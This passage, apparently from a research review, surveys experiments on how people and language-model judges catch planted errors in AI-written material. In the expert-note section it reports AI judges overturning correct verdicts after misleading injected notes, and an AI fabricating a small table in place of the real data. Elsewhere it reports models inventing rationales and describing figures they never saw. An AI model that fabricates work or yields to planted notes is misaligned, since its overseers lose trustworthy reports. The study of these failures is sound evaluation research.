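An experiment on news comes closest to a direct test. In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, Manghi asked 76 people at a laboratory in Rome for their views on immigration, economic policy, LGBT rights, and the EU and NATO. They then judged 30 short news items true or false in three rounds, each with seven true items and three false ones, and could earn €5 per round for a correct answer. In the first round, the false items were debunked claims written by people. In the second, ChatGPT had written them, but nobody told the participants. In the third, ChatGPT again wrote the false items, and every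 item came with a percentage estimate from Grok, another AI system, of how likely it was to be true.

The table converts Manghi's error rates into the measures used earlier. A hit is calling a false item false, and a false alarm is calling a true item false.

| Round | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: false items by people | 71% | 14% | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 2: false items by AI, undisclosed | 74% | 12% | 1.8 | 0.3 |
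| 3: false items by AI, with AI verdicts | 75% | 18% | 1.6 | 0.1 |

The AI's verdicts seem to have made people slightly more likely to call items false without making them better at telling true items from false ones. The differences are small, though, and the rise in rejected true items between the second and third rounds was only borderline significant (p = 0.055).

Agreement had a clearer effect. Suppose a woman's view on immigration lies halfway between neutral and one end of the scale. By Manghi's estimates, she is about 8 percentage points more likely to fall for a false item that fits her view than for one that doesn't. The difference was about 6 points in the first round, 1 point in the second, and 15 points in the third, when people could see the AI's percentage. The second-round estimate is too imprecise to show a real drop from the first.

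These figures assume that agreement affects false items as much as true ones. Manghi's main analysis pools accepted false items with rejected true ones, and 70% of the items were true, so much of the evidence comes from people rejecting true news they disliked. The pooled measure also detects only one kind of bias. If people say "true" more readily when they agree, they will accept more false items they agree with and reject more true items they disagree with, and both count towards the measure. But if they read less carefully when they agree, they will make more mistakes on both the true and the false items they agree with, and these mistakes push the measure in opposite directions. The result is therefore evidence of a shift in the criterion, like the results on political headlines, but provides little evidence about sensitivity.

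Manghi suggests that the AI's presence made people warier of news they disliked. This is plausible, but the third round always came last and used different news items, so the AI may not have caused the change. People also seemed to disregard percentages near the middle of the scale, whether or not this suited their politics.

Participants judged each item as a whole, as in the studies of political headlines, whereas the officials have to find one wrong figure in a mostly correct memo.

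### When the AI agrees or disagrees

Other experiments have recorded only whether people accept what an AI tells them. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots, one that searched left-leaning news outlets and one that searched right-leaning ones. In two studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each one and rated it again. The 412 people in the first study used both chatbots, and the 293 in the second chose one.

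The chatbots were right at least 80% of the time, but people also followed them when the advice was wrong. The table shows the average change in trust, in points on the five-point scale.

| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True, correctly called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, wrongly called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, correctly called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
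| False, wrongly called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When the chatbot called a headline true, people gained less trust in the headline if it was false. They may have noticed that something was wrong, or the chatbot may have had weaker sources to cite for a false claim.

The chatbot's politics made little difference. The headline's politics may have mattered more, but the result is hard to interpret. In the second study, He and colleagues write that trust in false headlines fell less when the headline matched the reader's politics, which would resemble a detection gap. But the coefficient they report for political distance is positive. As they define distance, that means trust fell less for headlines further from the reader's politics, perhaps because readers had little trust in those to begin with. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the result shouldn't count as evidence either way.

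People also chose chatbots that were likely to agree with them. In the second study, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. An official who can choose between AI systems may end up reading mostly memos that match their views.

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) directly varied whether an AI agreed with people's initial diagnoses. They gave 81 people eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each one, participants chose one of three diagnoses, heard an AI voice recommend a diagnosis with brief reasons, and chose again. They changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of the time when it agreed.

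The researchers call this confirmation bias, but an unbiased person would behave in much the same way, since only disagreement from a source that might know better gives anyone a reason to switch. We also can't tell whether people switched too often or too rarely, because the researchers didn't treat any of the diagnoses as correct. More relevantly, people took longer to decide after the AI contradicted them, much as Edwards and Smith's students took longer over arguments they disagreed with. But they may have spent the extra time comparing diagnoses, without checking the AI's reasons.

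Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When an AI system repeated a pathologist's own wrong estimate, it reinforced the mistake. The advice was congenial, but the pathologists had already made the same error themselves, so some may have missed it because they didn't know the right answer, however carefully they checked. The revenue figure in the memo avoids this problem because neither official has worked it out beforehand.

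Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured how far AI advice moves people's beliefs. In each of 160 rounds, 377 Americans saw a photograph of a face and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. They then read an AI recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. On average, people whose first estimate was about 62% or higher didn't change it when the AI said "over". They moved furthest when they were nearly certain and the AI contradicted them. The pattern was the same whether the AI was right or wrong.

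The Bayesian official from earlier goes from 80% to 93% confident after reading an analysis that agrees with her, whereas the average participant here would have stayed at 80%. Perhaps people stop thinking about advice once they see it agrees with them, which would also lead them to inspect it less. But they may have left the slider where it was because it seemed close enough. In the diagnosis experiment, people did become more confident when the AI agreed, possibly because it gave them reasons as well as a verdict.

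In both experiments, the AI's advice changed people's answers mostly when it contradicted them. So wrong advice may lead people to give up a right answer if they disagree with it, or to keep a wrong answer if they already agree with it. Neither experiment measured whether people can spot a mistake in the advice.

### Checking an AI that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies of whether people can catch an AI's mistakes on questions they can't easily answer themselves. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI was right 75% of the time, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

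In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, but they would have scored 75% by copying the AI's original answers.

Each participant had one question the AI had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 people (38%) got it right. The overall score implies that participants also gave wrong answers to about 18% of the questions the AI had answered correctly. The 38% figure overstates how many errors people caught. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the AI itself switched to the right answer. In another 12, the participant had apparently entered the wrong choice by mistake, broken the rules by looking up the answer, already known it, or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about 21% of the 192 errors, participants got the AI to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies,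 or both.

Half of the participants first read two AI-written arguments, one for each possible answer. When the AI's original answer was wrong, these participants were right more often than the others (p < 0.001), although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison. Across all questions, the arguments had no clear benefit.

It's unclear whether the arguments helped people recognise errors or just made them trust the AI less. People who read the arguments moved less towards the AI's answer, and this effect didn't clearly depend on whether the answer was wrong, which suggests they trusted the AI less. But lower trust alone should also have led them to reject more of its correct answers, and Recchia and colleagues found no sign of this.

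The second study gave people more time and money and used a stronger model, GPT-4. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Participants gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it and again after their research. Half received a list of AI-written questions to guide the research, but this didn't improve their accuracy. Both groups ended up right about 74% of the time, again no better than copying the AI.

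After doing their research, people were on average more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. One participant who had grown more confident in a wrong answer explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Someone who searches for errors and finds none can reasonably become more confident. Suppose a woman is 75% confident in the AI's answer. If the answer is wrong, she has a 40% chance of discovering this, and if it's right, she will find nothing against it. When she finds nothing, her confidence should rise to 83%, even if the answer is wrong. But in the 40% of wrong answers where she discovers the error, her confidence should drop to zero. Her average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 50%, whereas among Recchia and colleagues' participants it rose.

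Participants may have overestimated how good their research was. Suppose the woman starts out 75% confident and thinks she would catch 90% of wrong answers, but catches only 10%. Finding nothing will raise her confidence to 97%, and her average confidence in wrong answers will rise from 75% to 87%. Some participants may also have underrated the AI at first and corrected this later. Recchia and colleagues call the result confirmation bias, but the belief people were confirming was that the AI is usually right. An official could also overestimate their research by reading three articles about congestion charges, finding nothing about the €60 million, and becoming more confident that the figure is correct.

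Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the AI were less likely to reach the right answer. Harder questions might explain this, but Recchia and colleagues suggest that people did well partly by answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the AI on the rest. People who do this will catch an AI's errors mainly when the errors conflict with something they know, so unequal knowledge could produce a detection gap here too.

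### Wrong figures and a long record of wrong answers

Checking a figure against a table is much easier than researching the law of evidence. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's copied values against tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports. They could accept each value or flag it as wrong. This is close to the officials' task with the revenue figure, because everything they need is in front of them.

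Some participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, and their attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographic factors did. Sceptical participants caught more errors and were also more accurate overall, so they probably weren't just flagging more values. The survey covered AI and automation, so the results don't show whether people's views on climate change affected which errors they caught.

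Some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged one. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values than the others. An official who has to explain what is wrong with the memo may likewise not report errors that are tedious to explain. If supporters of the charge are less willing to write explanations, requiring them could widen the detection gap.

Participants' first three tables contained either all correct values or all wrong ones. Neither this difference nor a bonus for accuracy meaningfully affected how well they performed.

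*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

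When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the assistant that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%, which the researchers regard as equally persuasive. People without feedback didn't learn to distrust the assistant after four bad arguments in a row, even though they could in principle have worked out the answers to many of the questions.

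Jones and colleagues also recorded people's answers and confidence beforehand. On average, true claims were more persuasive than false ones only among people who had been confident in their first answer. Similarly, Deans-Browne and Singmann found that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good political arguments from bad ones. In both studies, people with stronger views may have thought more about the subject. But Jones and colleagues measured whether the assistant changed people's minds, so someone who noticed a flaw in its argument and still gave in would count as persuaded.

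Anyone who recalculates the memo's revenue and sees that it should be €50 million gets some feedback on the AI, and may decide to check everything else. If opponents of the charge are more likely to do the sum, they are also more likely to discover that the memo is unreliable, and the detection gap could grow as the two officials read on. However, the greenhouse gas experiment is evidence against this, because people who met errors at the start did no better later.

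### Errors that are too harsh or too generous

The direction of an error can also matter. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), a news report, describes an experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's work, a checklist of what was right and wrong in it, and a score of 5 out of 10 attributed to either an AI system or a human colleague. The work deserved either an 8 or a 2, so the score was always three points too low or too high. The teachers then gave their own grade.

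When the score was too low, the teachers' grades were on average 22% further from the correct one if they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had set the score. When the score was too high, who they thought had set it made no significant difference.

The teachers rated the AI as less fair and less competent than a human colleague, yet they deferred to it more when it was harsh. This is compatible with the greenhouse gas experiment, in which sceptics caught more errors, because that experiment compared people who were sceptical of AI with people who weren't. Among the teachers too, those most confident with technology deferred the most. The teachers also seem to have taken a harsh score as a sign of competence, since higher ratings of the AI's ability and responsibility accounted for over half of the effect.

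This experiment compared human and AI labels on the same planted error but didn't measure error detection directly. A teacher who left the grade at 5 may have missed the mistake, or may have seen it and deferred to the AI anyway. The experiment also didn't vary what teachers believed about the student beforehand.

If people trust a strict machine more than a generous one, they may also trust a cautious forecast more than an optimistic one. If the correct revenue figure were €50 million, officials might be more likely to accept an incorrect figure of €40 million than one of €60 million. The detection gap could also differ between the two errors, because the higher figure strengthens the case for the charge and the lower one weakens it.

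### Automation bias as a rival explanation

People can miss errors because they trust the AI, even if they have no opinion about the topic. One reason is that checking seems pointless to someone who expects few errors. An official who thinks 2% of the figures in AI memos are wrong expects to check 50 figures for every error she finds, while one who thinks 20% are wrong expects to check only five. If the real rate is 20%, the first official will probably check too little and miss errors, whether or not she agrees with the memo.

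Trust can also make her dismiss an error she has found in a passage she checked. Suppose she multiplies the three numbers in her head, gets €50 million and sees that the memo says €60 million. She knows that she gets calculations like this wrong 5% of the time. If she thinks the AI gets 2% of its figures wrong, there is only about a 28% chance that the mistake is the AI's, so she should suspect her own arithmetic. If she thinks the AI gets 20% wrong, the chance is about 83%. She could settle the matter with a calculator, but if she trusts the AI and is in a hurry, she may assume the memo is right and move on.

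Automation bias can hide a detection gap as well as create one. Suppose opponents of the charge would catch 60% of the errors in a human colleague's memo, and supporters 40%. If both groups inspect half as many passages when an AI wrote the memo, and nothing else changes, they catch 30% and 20%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 10 only because both groups check less.

Agreement can also increase trust. A supporter who sees the AI recommend the charge may decide the AI is good, as people did with advisers who agreed with them in Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments, and then check less of the memo and miss more errors. Her trust would then be a result of the agreement, which is another reason for an experimenter to ask about trust before showing her the memo.

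Telling some readers that a human wrote the advice could separate the two explanations. If trust in AI is the only cause of missed errors, those readers should catch more errors, and supporters and opponents who trust AI equally should catch the same number, whoever they think wrote the advice. If agreement matters by itself, a gap between supporters and opponents should remain even when they think a human wrote the advice. Mahoney's study is weak evidence that such a gap can occur, since its reviewers thought they were judging another researcher's work.

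Automation bias doesn't easily explain Manghi's results either. If people had simply trusted the AI's percentages, their politics should have mattered less in the round where they could see those percentages, but they seemed to matter more.

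## Language models as evaluators

An official who doesn't trust the memo could ask a second AI system to check it. Language models are also convenient subjects for experiments on checking. Unlike a person, a model can read the same memo hundreds of times without remembering earlier readings, and the experimenter can change one thing each time.

### How often models find planted errors

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts that researchers had submitted to a machine-learning conference. One kind of edit raised the speed-up stated in the abstract above the one reported in the results. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed the manuscripts. Both are well behind the best current systems. An error counted as detected only if the review identified where it was and what was wrong.

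The models found 12.1% of the errors on average, about as many as the orthopaedic reviewers and far fewer than the *BMJ* reviewers. Detection varied widely by model and type of error. When given only the text, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08, and Qwen2.5-VL caught 28%. They caught 36% and 1%, respectively, of the figures that contradicted other figures in the paper. Neither model noticed any of the edits that reversed the direction of a trend, although that kind of error is among the most likely to affect a paper's conclusion.

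Detection rates were similarly low in another test. Nils Dycke and Iryna Gurevych altered a finding, result or conclusion in each of a set of papers so that the reasoning no longer held. *ProReviewer* reports results for seven AI reviewing systems on 115 of these papers. The best system's reviews mentioned 27% of the errors, and the other systems' reviews mentioned between 2% and 21%.

But models have done much better on other tasks. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment plans from published papers and made a second version of each with one methodological flaw, typically by changing about 2% of the text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 saw both versions and picked the sound one in 77.9% of 1,858 pairs. A pair counted as correct only if the model picked the sound version in both orders, so guessing would have scored 25%.

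*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge research proposals before anyone had run the experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 approved 77.0% of 100 proposals that human reviewers considered sound. After the researchers inserted severe mismatches between the hypothesis and the experiment, it approved 1.0%.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted flaws, such as a reversed effect of age, in statistical models that predict how stroke patients will fare. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, could invent patients and see what each statistical model predicted for them, but it couldn't look inside the models. It audited 24 flawed models three times each and found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs (96%).

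| Task | Share of flaws caught | What counts as catching one | What the AI had to work with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review a manuscript (Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large) | 12% | Naming the error and its location | The manuscript |
| Review a paper with faulty reasoning (best of seven systems) | 27% | Mentioning it among the weaknesses | The paper, one section at a time |
| Compare two versions of a plan (Claude Opus 5) | 78% | Picking the sound version in both orders | Both versions side by side |
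| Judge a proposal with a severe flaw (GPT-5.4) | 99% | Rejecting the proposal, for any reason | The proposal |
| Audit a clinical prediction model (GPT-6 Astra) | 96% | Describing the flaw in a form that a program can check | Unlimited test patients and a calculator |

The results can't be ranked because their definitions of success differ too much. GPT-5.4 succeeded if it rejected a flawed proposal, even without naming the flaw, while Opus 5 only had to identify the worse of two plans. An AI system that checks the memo won't have a corrected copy to compare it with. When Ebadian and colleagues had Opus 5 score each plan separately, it gave the sound version the higher score in only 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

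Differences in the severity of the errors explain some of the spread. On the proposals with inserted mismatches, GPT-5.4 had a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 23% (d′ of about 3.1). On proposals that human reviewers considered unsound for other reasons, its rates were 65% and 25% (d′ of about 1.0). Some of this difference may reflect disagreement about which proposals were unsound, since the human reviewers had seen the full papers, including the results. But Ho and colleagues also report that GPT-5.4 remained insensitive to subtler flaws that they inserted themselves. Similarly, the only flaw that GPT-6 Astra missed was the smallest of the reversed effects.

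Access to evidence matters too. GPT-6 Astra could test a suspicion by asking for more predictions, and it typically made about 12 calculator calls per audit. Alharbi's models had no such option. But more evidence doesn't always help. Alharbi's models found fewer errors and gave the papers higher scores when they received the figures along with the text. In half of the reviews they wrote without figures, they described figures they had never seen. A system that searched the scientific literature before judging Ho and colleagues' proposals still approved 66% of the unsound ones, even at a demanding threshold.

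The 96% detection rate came with many complaints about sound material. Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra eight statistical models without planted flaws, and it reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs. Across all the audits, 60% of the reports that a program could check failed the check. Most of those described something real but small, though 15% of all checkable reports matched nothing in the audited model. When the AI found a planted flaw, it listed that flaw first 68 times out of 69. An official who reads only the first complaint would therefore usually see the flaw in a flawed memo, but might waste time on a sound one.

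Rerunning a language model on the same error adds little information. In the clinical audits, the three runs on each flawed model always agreed on whether there was a planted flaw to report, so Liu and Yang treated their 72 runs as only 24 independent tests. A precise estimate of a language model's detection gap therefore requires many different errors.

### Telling a model to check

Alharbi also tried instructing the models to check numbers in the abstract against the results and tables, and claims about figures against the figures themselves. The hit rate rose from 12.1% to 22.2%, so the models still missed 78% of the errors.

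The instruction may have made the models check more parts of the manuscripts, or it may have lowered their threshold for objecting. A drop of about 0.40 in the criterion, with no change in sensitivity, would account for the whole increase. False alarm rates could distinguish these explanations, but Alharbi used the instruction only on manuscripts with planted errors and scored only whether the reviews named those errors.

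Ho and colleagues gave 12 models a strict prompt to call a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong, and they did record how the models treated sound proposals. In the table, a hit is rejecting an unsound proposal and a false alarm is rejecting a sound one.

| Model and prompt | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, standard prompt | 26% | 8% | 0.75 | 1.02 |
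| Average of 12 models, strict prompt | 80% | 64% | 0.49 | −0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard prompt | 28% | 3% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 72% | 34% | 1.01 | −0.08 |

With the strict prompt, the models rejected three times as many unsound proposals as before and almost eight times as many sound ones. The average d′ values are rough because they come from pooled rates, but they show no improvement in telling the two apart. Even Opus 4.6, which had the best overall score under the strict prompt, was slightly worse at this than before.

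Telling a model what to look for seems more useful than telling it to be harsh. On 896 of their harder pairs of plans, Ebadian and colleagues told two models that one plan in each pair contained a flaw, and accuracy improved. Naming the kind of flaw, such as an unfair comparison, brought the largest further gain. A model always has to choose one plan in this format, so it can't raise its score just by objecting more often, and the gains must come from distinguishing flawed plans from sound ones better.

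Alharbi's instruction also listed specific things to compare, so it may have improved discrimination as well. For the memo, "recalculate every total from the figures given" is likely to work better than "be critical".

### From prestige to agreement

Alharbi also tested whether models go easier on famous authors. The models reviewed each manuscript with planted errors in three forms: without author names, with affiliations to top universities, and with affiliations to invented institutions that sounded small. Compared with anonymous review, the odds of finding an error were 1.09 times as high for the prestigious affiliations and 1.04 times as high for the obscure ones. Both differences could easily be chance. Judging by the reported p-value, prestigious affiliations are unlikely to change the hit rate by more than about 3 percentage points.

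This design already combines planted errors with prestige, which might bias the evaluator. If agreement with the conclusion replaced prestige, the design would test for a detection gap. The same error appears in every condition, so a difference in detection rates can't be due to one group of errors being harder to find.

An experimenter can make a paper look prestigious by editing its first page, but changing whether a model agrees with the paper requires changing either the paper's conclusion, as in Mahoney's study of behaviourists, or the model's prior. A typical machine-learning paper concludes that a new method works better than older ones, and a model probably has no prior view on a new method. Congestion charges would be a better subject because a model is more likely to have a prior view on them.

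The errors would also have to be easier to find. If a model catches 12% of the errors in advice it disagrees with, the detection gap can't exceed 12 points, even if the model catches none of the errors in advice it agrees with.

The lack of a prestige effect is only weak evidence that agreement would have no effect. An author's affiliation gives a reader some reason to expect careful work, but it doesn't make the conclusion any more or less welcome. The two models tested were also older and missed most errors in every condition.

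### What counts as a model's prior

A language model's prior could be a disposition from its training, a view supplied in the prompt, or a role it is told to play.

A model's disposition from training is the closest thing it has to a person's own opinion. If asked in a new conversation whether a congestion charge would benefit a typical city, a model will give an answer that reflects the text it learned from and its developers' later training. An experimenter can't assign this view at random, so she has to measure it before the model sees any advice, preferably with several wordings of the question, since the answer may depend on the wording.

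A tendency to approve of everything isn't a prior in this sense. Alharbi's models gave scores of about 7 out of 10 to papers that human reviewers had scored at 3.4, and Ho and colleagues' 12 models approved 74% of the unsound proposals when given the standard prompt. A model with this tendency need not have a detection gap, because it may miss errors equally often whether or not it already agrees with the advice.

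Training can also change how many errors a model finds without giving it an opinion on the subject. In *ProReviewer*, two systems trained only on example reviews found 2% and 5% of the errors. A third system, built on the same underlying model but also trained with rewards for detailed, well-grounded reviews, found 17%. The first two may have learned what a review looks like without learning to check a paper.

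A view supplied in the prompt is much easier to vary. An official might write "we expect the charge to work, please check this memo" or "our chief economist has already approved this memo". The first expresses a belief about congestion charges, but the second is a verdict on the memo itself, so an evaluator has good reason to give it more weight when judging whether the memo contains errors. In the earlier Bayesian example, an official who was 80% confident in the charge still expected flaws in 22% of the analyses that agreed with her. If a competent economist really had checked those analyses, the official could reasonably expect far fewer of them to be flawed.

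Finally, an experimenter can assign the model a persona, such as a councillor who has campaigned for congestion charges for ten years, and then give it the opposite persona and the same memo. Kahan's tables about handgun bans would suit this method because each has one right answer and people's politics affected how often they found it.

A model told to play a campaigner may leave out errors it could recognise, because it has learned that campaigners overlook faults in their own side's arguments. To test this, the experimenter could end the role-play and ask the model to list every error in the memo. Being asked again might itself prompt a closer look, so she would need to compare the list with one from a model that had read the memo without a persona. If both lists are equally complete, the persona probably affected what the model reported more than what it could recognise.

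A gap that arises in one of these ways may therefore not appear in the others. An official who wants to know whether her AI checker shares her blind spots should care most about the disposition it acquired in training and what she puts in the prompt.

### A false note from an expert

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied verdicts supplied in AI judges' prompts. The judges had to decide whether another AI system had completed a task, such as copying 200 customer records into a database. The judges could query the database, open files and run code, and the researchers knew the right answer from automatic checks. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B each judged about 980 pieces of work from five sets of tasks.

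Each judge first assessed every piece of work three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a note, either true or false, that contradicted this verdict and had the judge assess the work three more times. According to the note, an expert had reviewed the work and determined "with confidence" either that it met all the requirements or that it left some unmet.

Judges reversed 31% of their correct verdicts after reading the contradicting note, averaged over the 20 combinations of judge and task set. Counting every verdict equally, they reversed about a quarter. The rate ranged from 3% for Sonnet 4.6 on software repairs to 77% for Qwen3-235B on database tasks (36 of only 47 verdicts). A much weaker note, whose author admitted having "only skimmed" the work, still led judges to reverse 11% on average.

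Some of these changes are missed errors, where a judge passes work it had correctly failed before. Others are false alarms, where it fails good work.

| Judge | Failed work that it passed after a favourable note | Good work that it failed after an unfavourable note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13% | 36% |

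Both columns count only work that the judge had assessed correctly without a note. Being accurate without notes gave a judge little protection against misleading ones. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four judges without notes, at 76%, but its accuracy would have dropped to 47%, the lowest of the four, if every note had pointed to the wrong assessment.

On four of the five task sets, it was easier to turn judges against good work than to make them accept bad work. The exception was software repair, where judges passed 36% of the failures they had previously caught and failed 21% of the good repairs. Brown and colleagues suspect this is partly because the repairs often came with tests that the code had passed, even when the repair was wrong. If so, judges may be more likely to overlook a flaw when the final result looks right, much as Evans's students accepted bad logic that led to a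 believable conclusion. But nobody removed the passing tests to see whether the effect disappeared, and the judges may also have seen these well-known tasks in training.

### Where the judges went wrong

The three steps behind a hit rate (inspecting a passage, recognising the error and reporting it) help to explain the failures. Brown and colleagues had a panel of models compare each judge's work with and without the note. In between two thirds and three quarters of the harmful changes for the two Claude judges, the judge investigated much as before, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. In the customer records task, one judge confirmed that all 200 records had arrived, then wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and gave the work a failing grade. A judge that treats a real error this way inspects the passage and recognises the error but does not report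 it.

Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B more often stopped looking too early or invented evidence to support the note. One published example of stopping early closely resembles how we would expect a supporter of the charge to read the memo. An AI system had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees, but it made up a table of 12 employees and analysed that. Without a note, a judge used its tools 30 times, found the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. Given a note that the work met every requirement, the judge used its tools 11 times and never opened the real tables. It noticed the made-up data but called this a minor concern and rated the work 95% complete.

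Deferring to an expert can be the right choice. Suppose a judge's verdicts are right 76% of the time and the expert is assumed to be right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the expert will be right in about 86% of their disagreements, so the judge should usually defer. But the decision should also depend on the strength of the judge's evidence in each case. Without the note, the judge in the customer records task gave a 99% probability that the work had succeeded. At that level of confidence, an expert who disagreed would have only about a 16% chance of being right.

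The Claude judges were also more likely to change a correct verdict when they had investigated for longer. They may have kept searching for a way to agree with the expert. Alternatively, difficult cases may take longer to investigate and leave more room for doubt, in which case the longer investigation did not cause the changes.

These results complicate the advice to tell a model to check. Brown and colleagues tried several remedies on Sonnet 4.6, where the note had overturned 18% of correct verdicts. Requiring the model to cite specific evidence for each requirement reduced this only to 16%, while a one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable reduced it to 5%. An instruction to verify can help if a model hasn't checked, as Alharbi's probably hadn't, but if it has already found the right answer, the prompt needs to give it a reason to keep that answer.

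The warning also made the true notes less effective, reducing the share of Sonnet 4.6's wrong verdicts that they corrected from 30% to 12%.

Brown and colleagues call the effect confirmation bias, but it may have more to do with trust. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 was given failed work and a note saying that certain types of error were present, then marked the types it found. When the note cited a domain expert, the model added 80% of the types it had previously left unmarked. When the note cited another AI judge, it added 38%. The test counted the errors the model reported and did not measure how many real ones it missed. But the source of the note mattered, and a model that already holds a view has no source to defer to. The notes were also verdicts on the work itself, so simply expecting congestion charges to succeed would probably sway a judge less.

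### Reasons that change with the label

A model that has to explain its verdict may give reasons that did not influence it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call this rationalisation bias. They had AI judges compare two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences from the document. The judges saw the summaries without labels, with correct labels, with the labels swapped, or with an official-looking badge unrelated to quality. The summaries never changed, so a judge that relied only on the text should have given the same ranking and reasons every time.

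Tapwal and colleagues report that the labels and badges had a substantial influence. They also compared the explanations when swapping the labels left the ranking unchanged, to see whether the stated reasons had still shifted towards the label. These measures all cover rankings and explanations. The summaries contained no planted errors, so the experiment can't show that a label made a judge miss one.

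Planted errors offer some protection against invented reasons. If a model says it rejected the memo because the revenue should be €50 million, the experimenter can confirm that this is the planted error. She can't check a complaint that the memo "lacks balance" in the same way. This is another reason to give credit only for errors that the evaluator names.

Tapwal and colleagues tested a remedy in which the judge first writes notes on each summary, with quotations from the source. The judge cannot change the notes afterward and must base its scores on them alone. They report that this made judges much less sensitive to labels. A model checking the memo could likewise write down the result of every calculation before it learns what the official thinks of the charge.

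Models also contradicted themselves in Ebadian and colleagues' comparisons of experiment plans. One flawed plan left failed attempts out of a success rate. A model called this omission a red flag when the sound plan came first, but praised it for solving a problem when the flawed plan came first. When models were right in only one order, it was usually the one with the sound plan first. Reading a plan first may create a preference that the model then defends, much as it might defend a prior opinion, but the researchers say they have no clear explanation for the order effect.

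Other mistakes seem to come from what the models had learned in training. Some models accepted a flawed plan because it followed common practice in the field. In one case, a model claimed to remember the published paper, misquoted it and chose the flawed plan because it matched the misquotation. These are the closest examples here of a model overlooking a flaw because of its prior beliefs. However, Ebadian and colleagues found them by reading the explanations for wrong answers. They didn't measure what the models believed beforehand, and the same beliefs may have helped the models get other pairs right.

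No published study appears to have planted errors in documents and compared how many a model finds when it agrees with the conclusion and when it disagrees. A small change to Brown and colleagues' experiment could provide part of this comparison. They paired each piece of work only with the note that contradicted the judge's first verdict, so they have no hit rates for the same failed work under both notes. If the judge saw each piece of failed work once with a favourable note and once with an unfavourable one, the difference in hit rates would be the detection gap for a supplied verdict. To measure the gap for a model's own view, they would have to leave out the notes and use conclusions on which the model already had an opinion.

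## How to run a direct test

Mahoney's study had many of the parts of a direct test, but all of the reviewers came from one camp, nobody asked them what they believed, and the error was an accident. A researcher could fix these problems, and replace the manuscript with AI advice, in six steps:

1. At least a month before the task, ask people about a dozen local policies, including the congestion charge. For each one, ask how likely it is to benefit the city and, separately, how much they want it. Ask about trust in AI too. Then invite similar numbers of supporters and opponents.
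2. Have an AI system write two memos on each policy that present the same evidence but make opposite recommendations.
3. Make a clean copy of each memo and several copies with one planted error.
4. Give every evaluator one randomly chosen copy per policy, so that about half of their memos agree with them and about half contain an error.
5. Ask evaluators to mark each passage they think is wrong and to say briefly why.
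6. Have people who don't know the evaluator's views or the memo's recommendation decide which reports identify a planted error.

The delay in the first step makes it harder for people to connect the survey with the memos. Edwards and Smith waited four to six weeks. Opinions can change in that time, so the researcher should avoid policies that are in the news.

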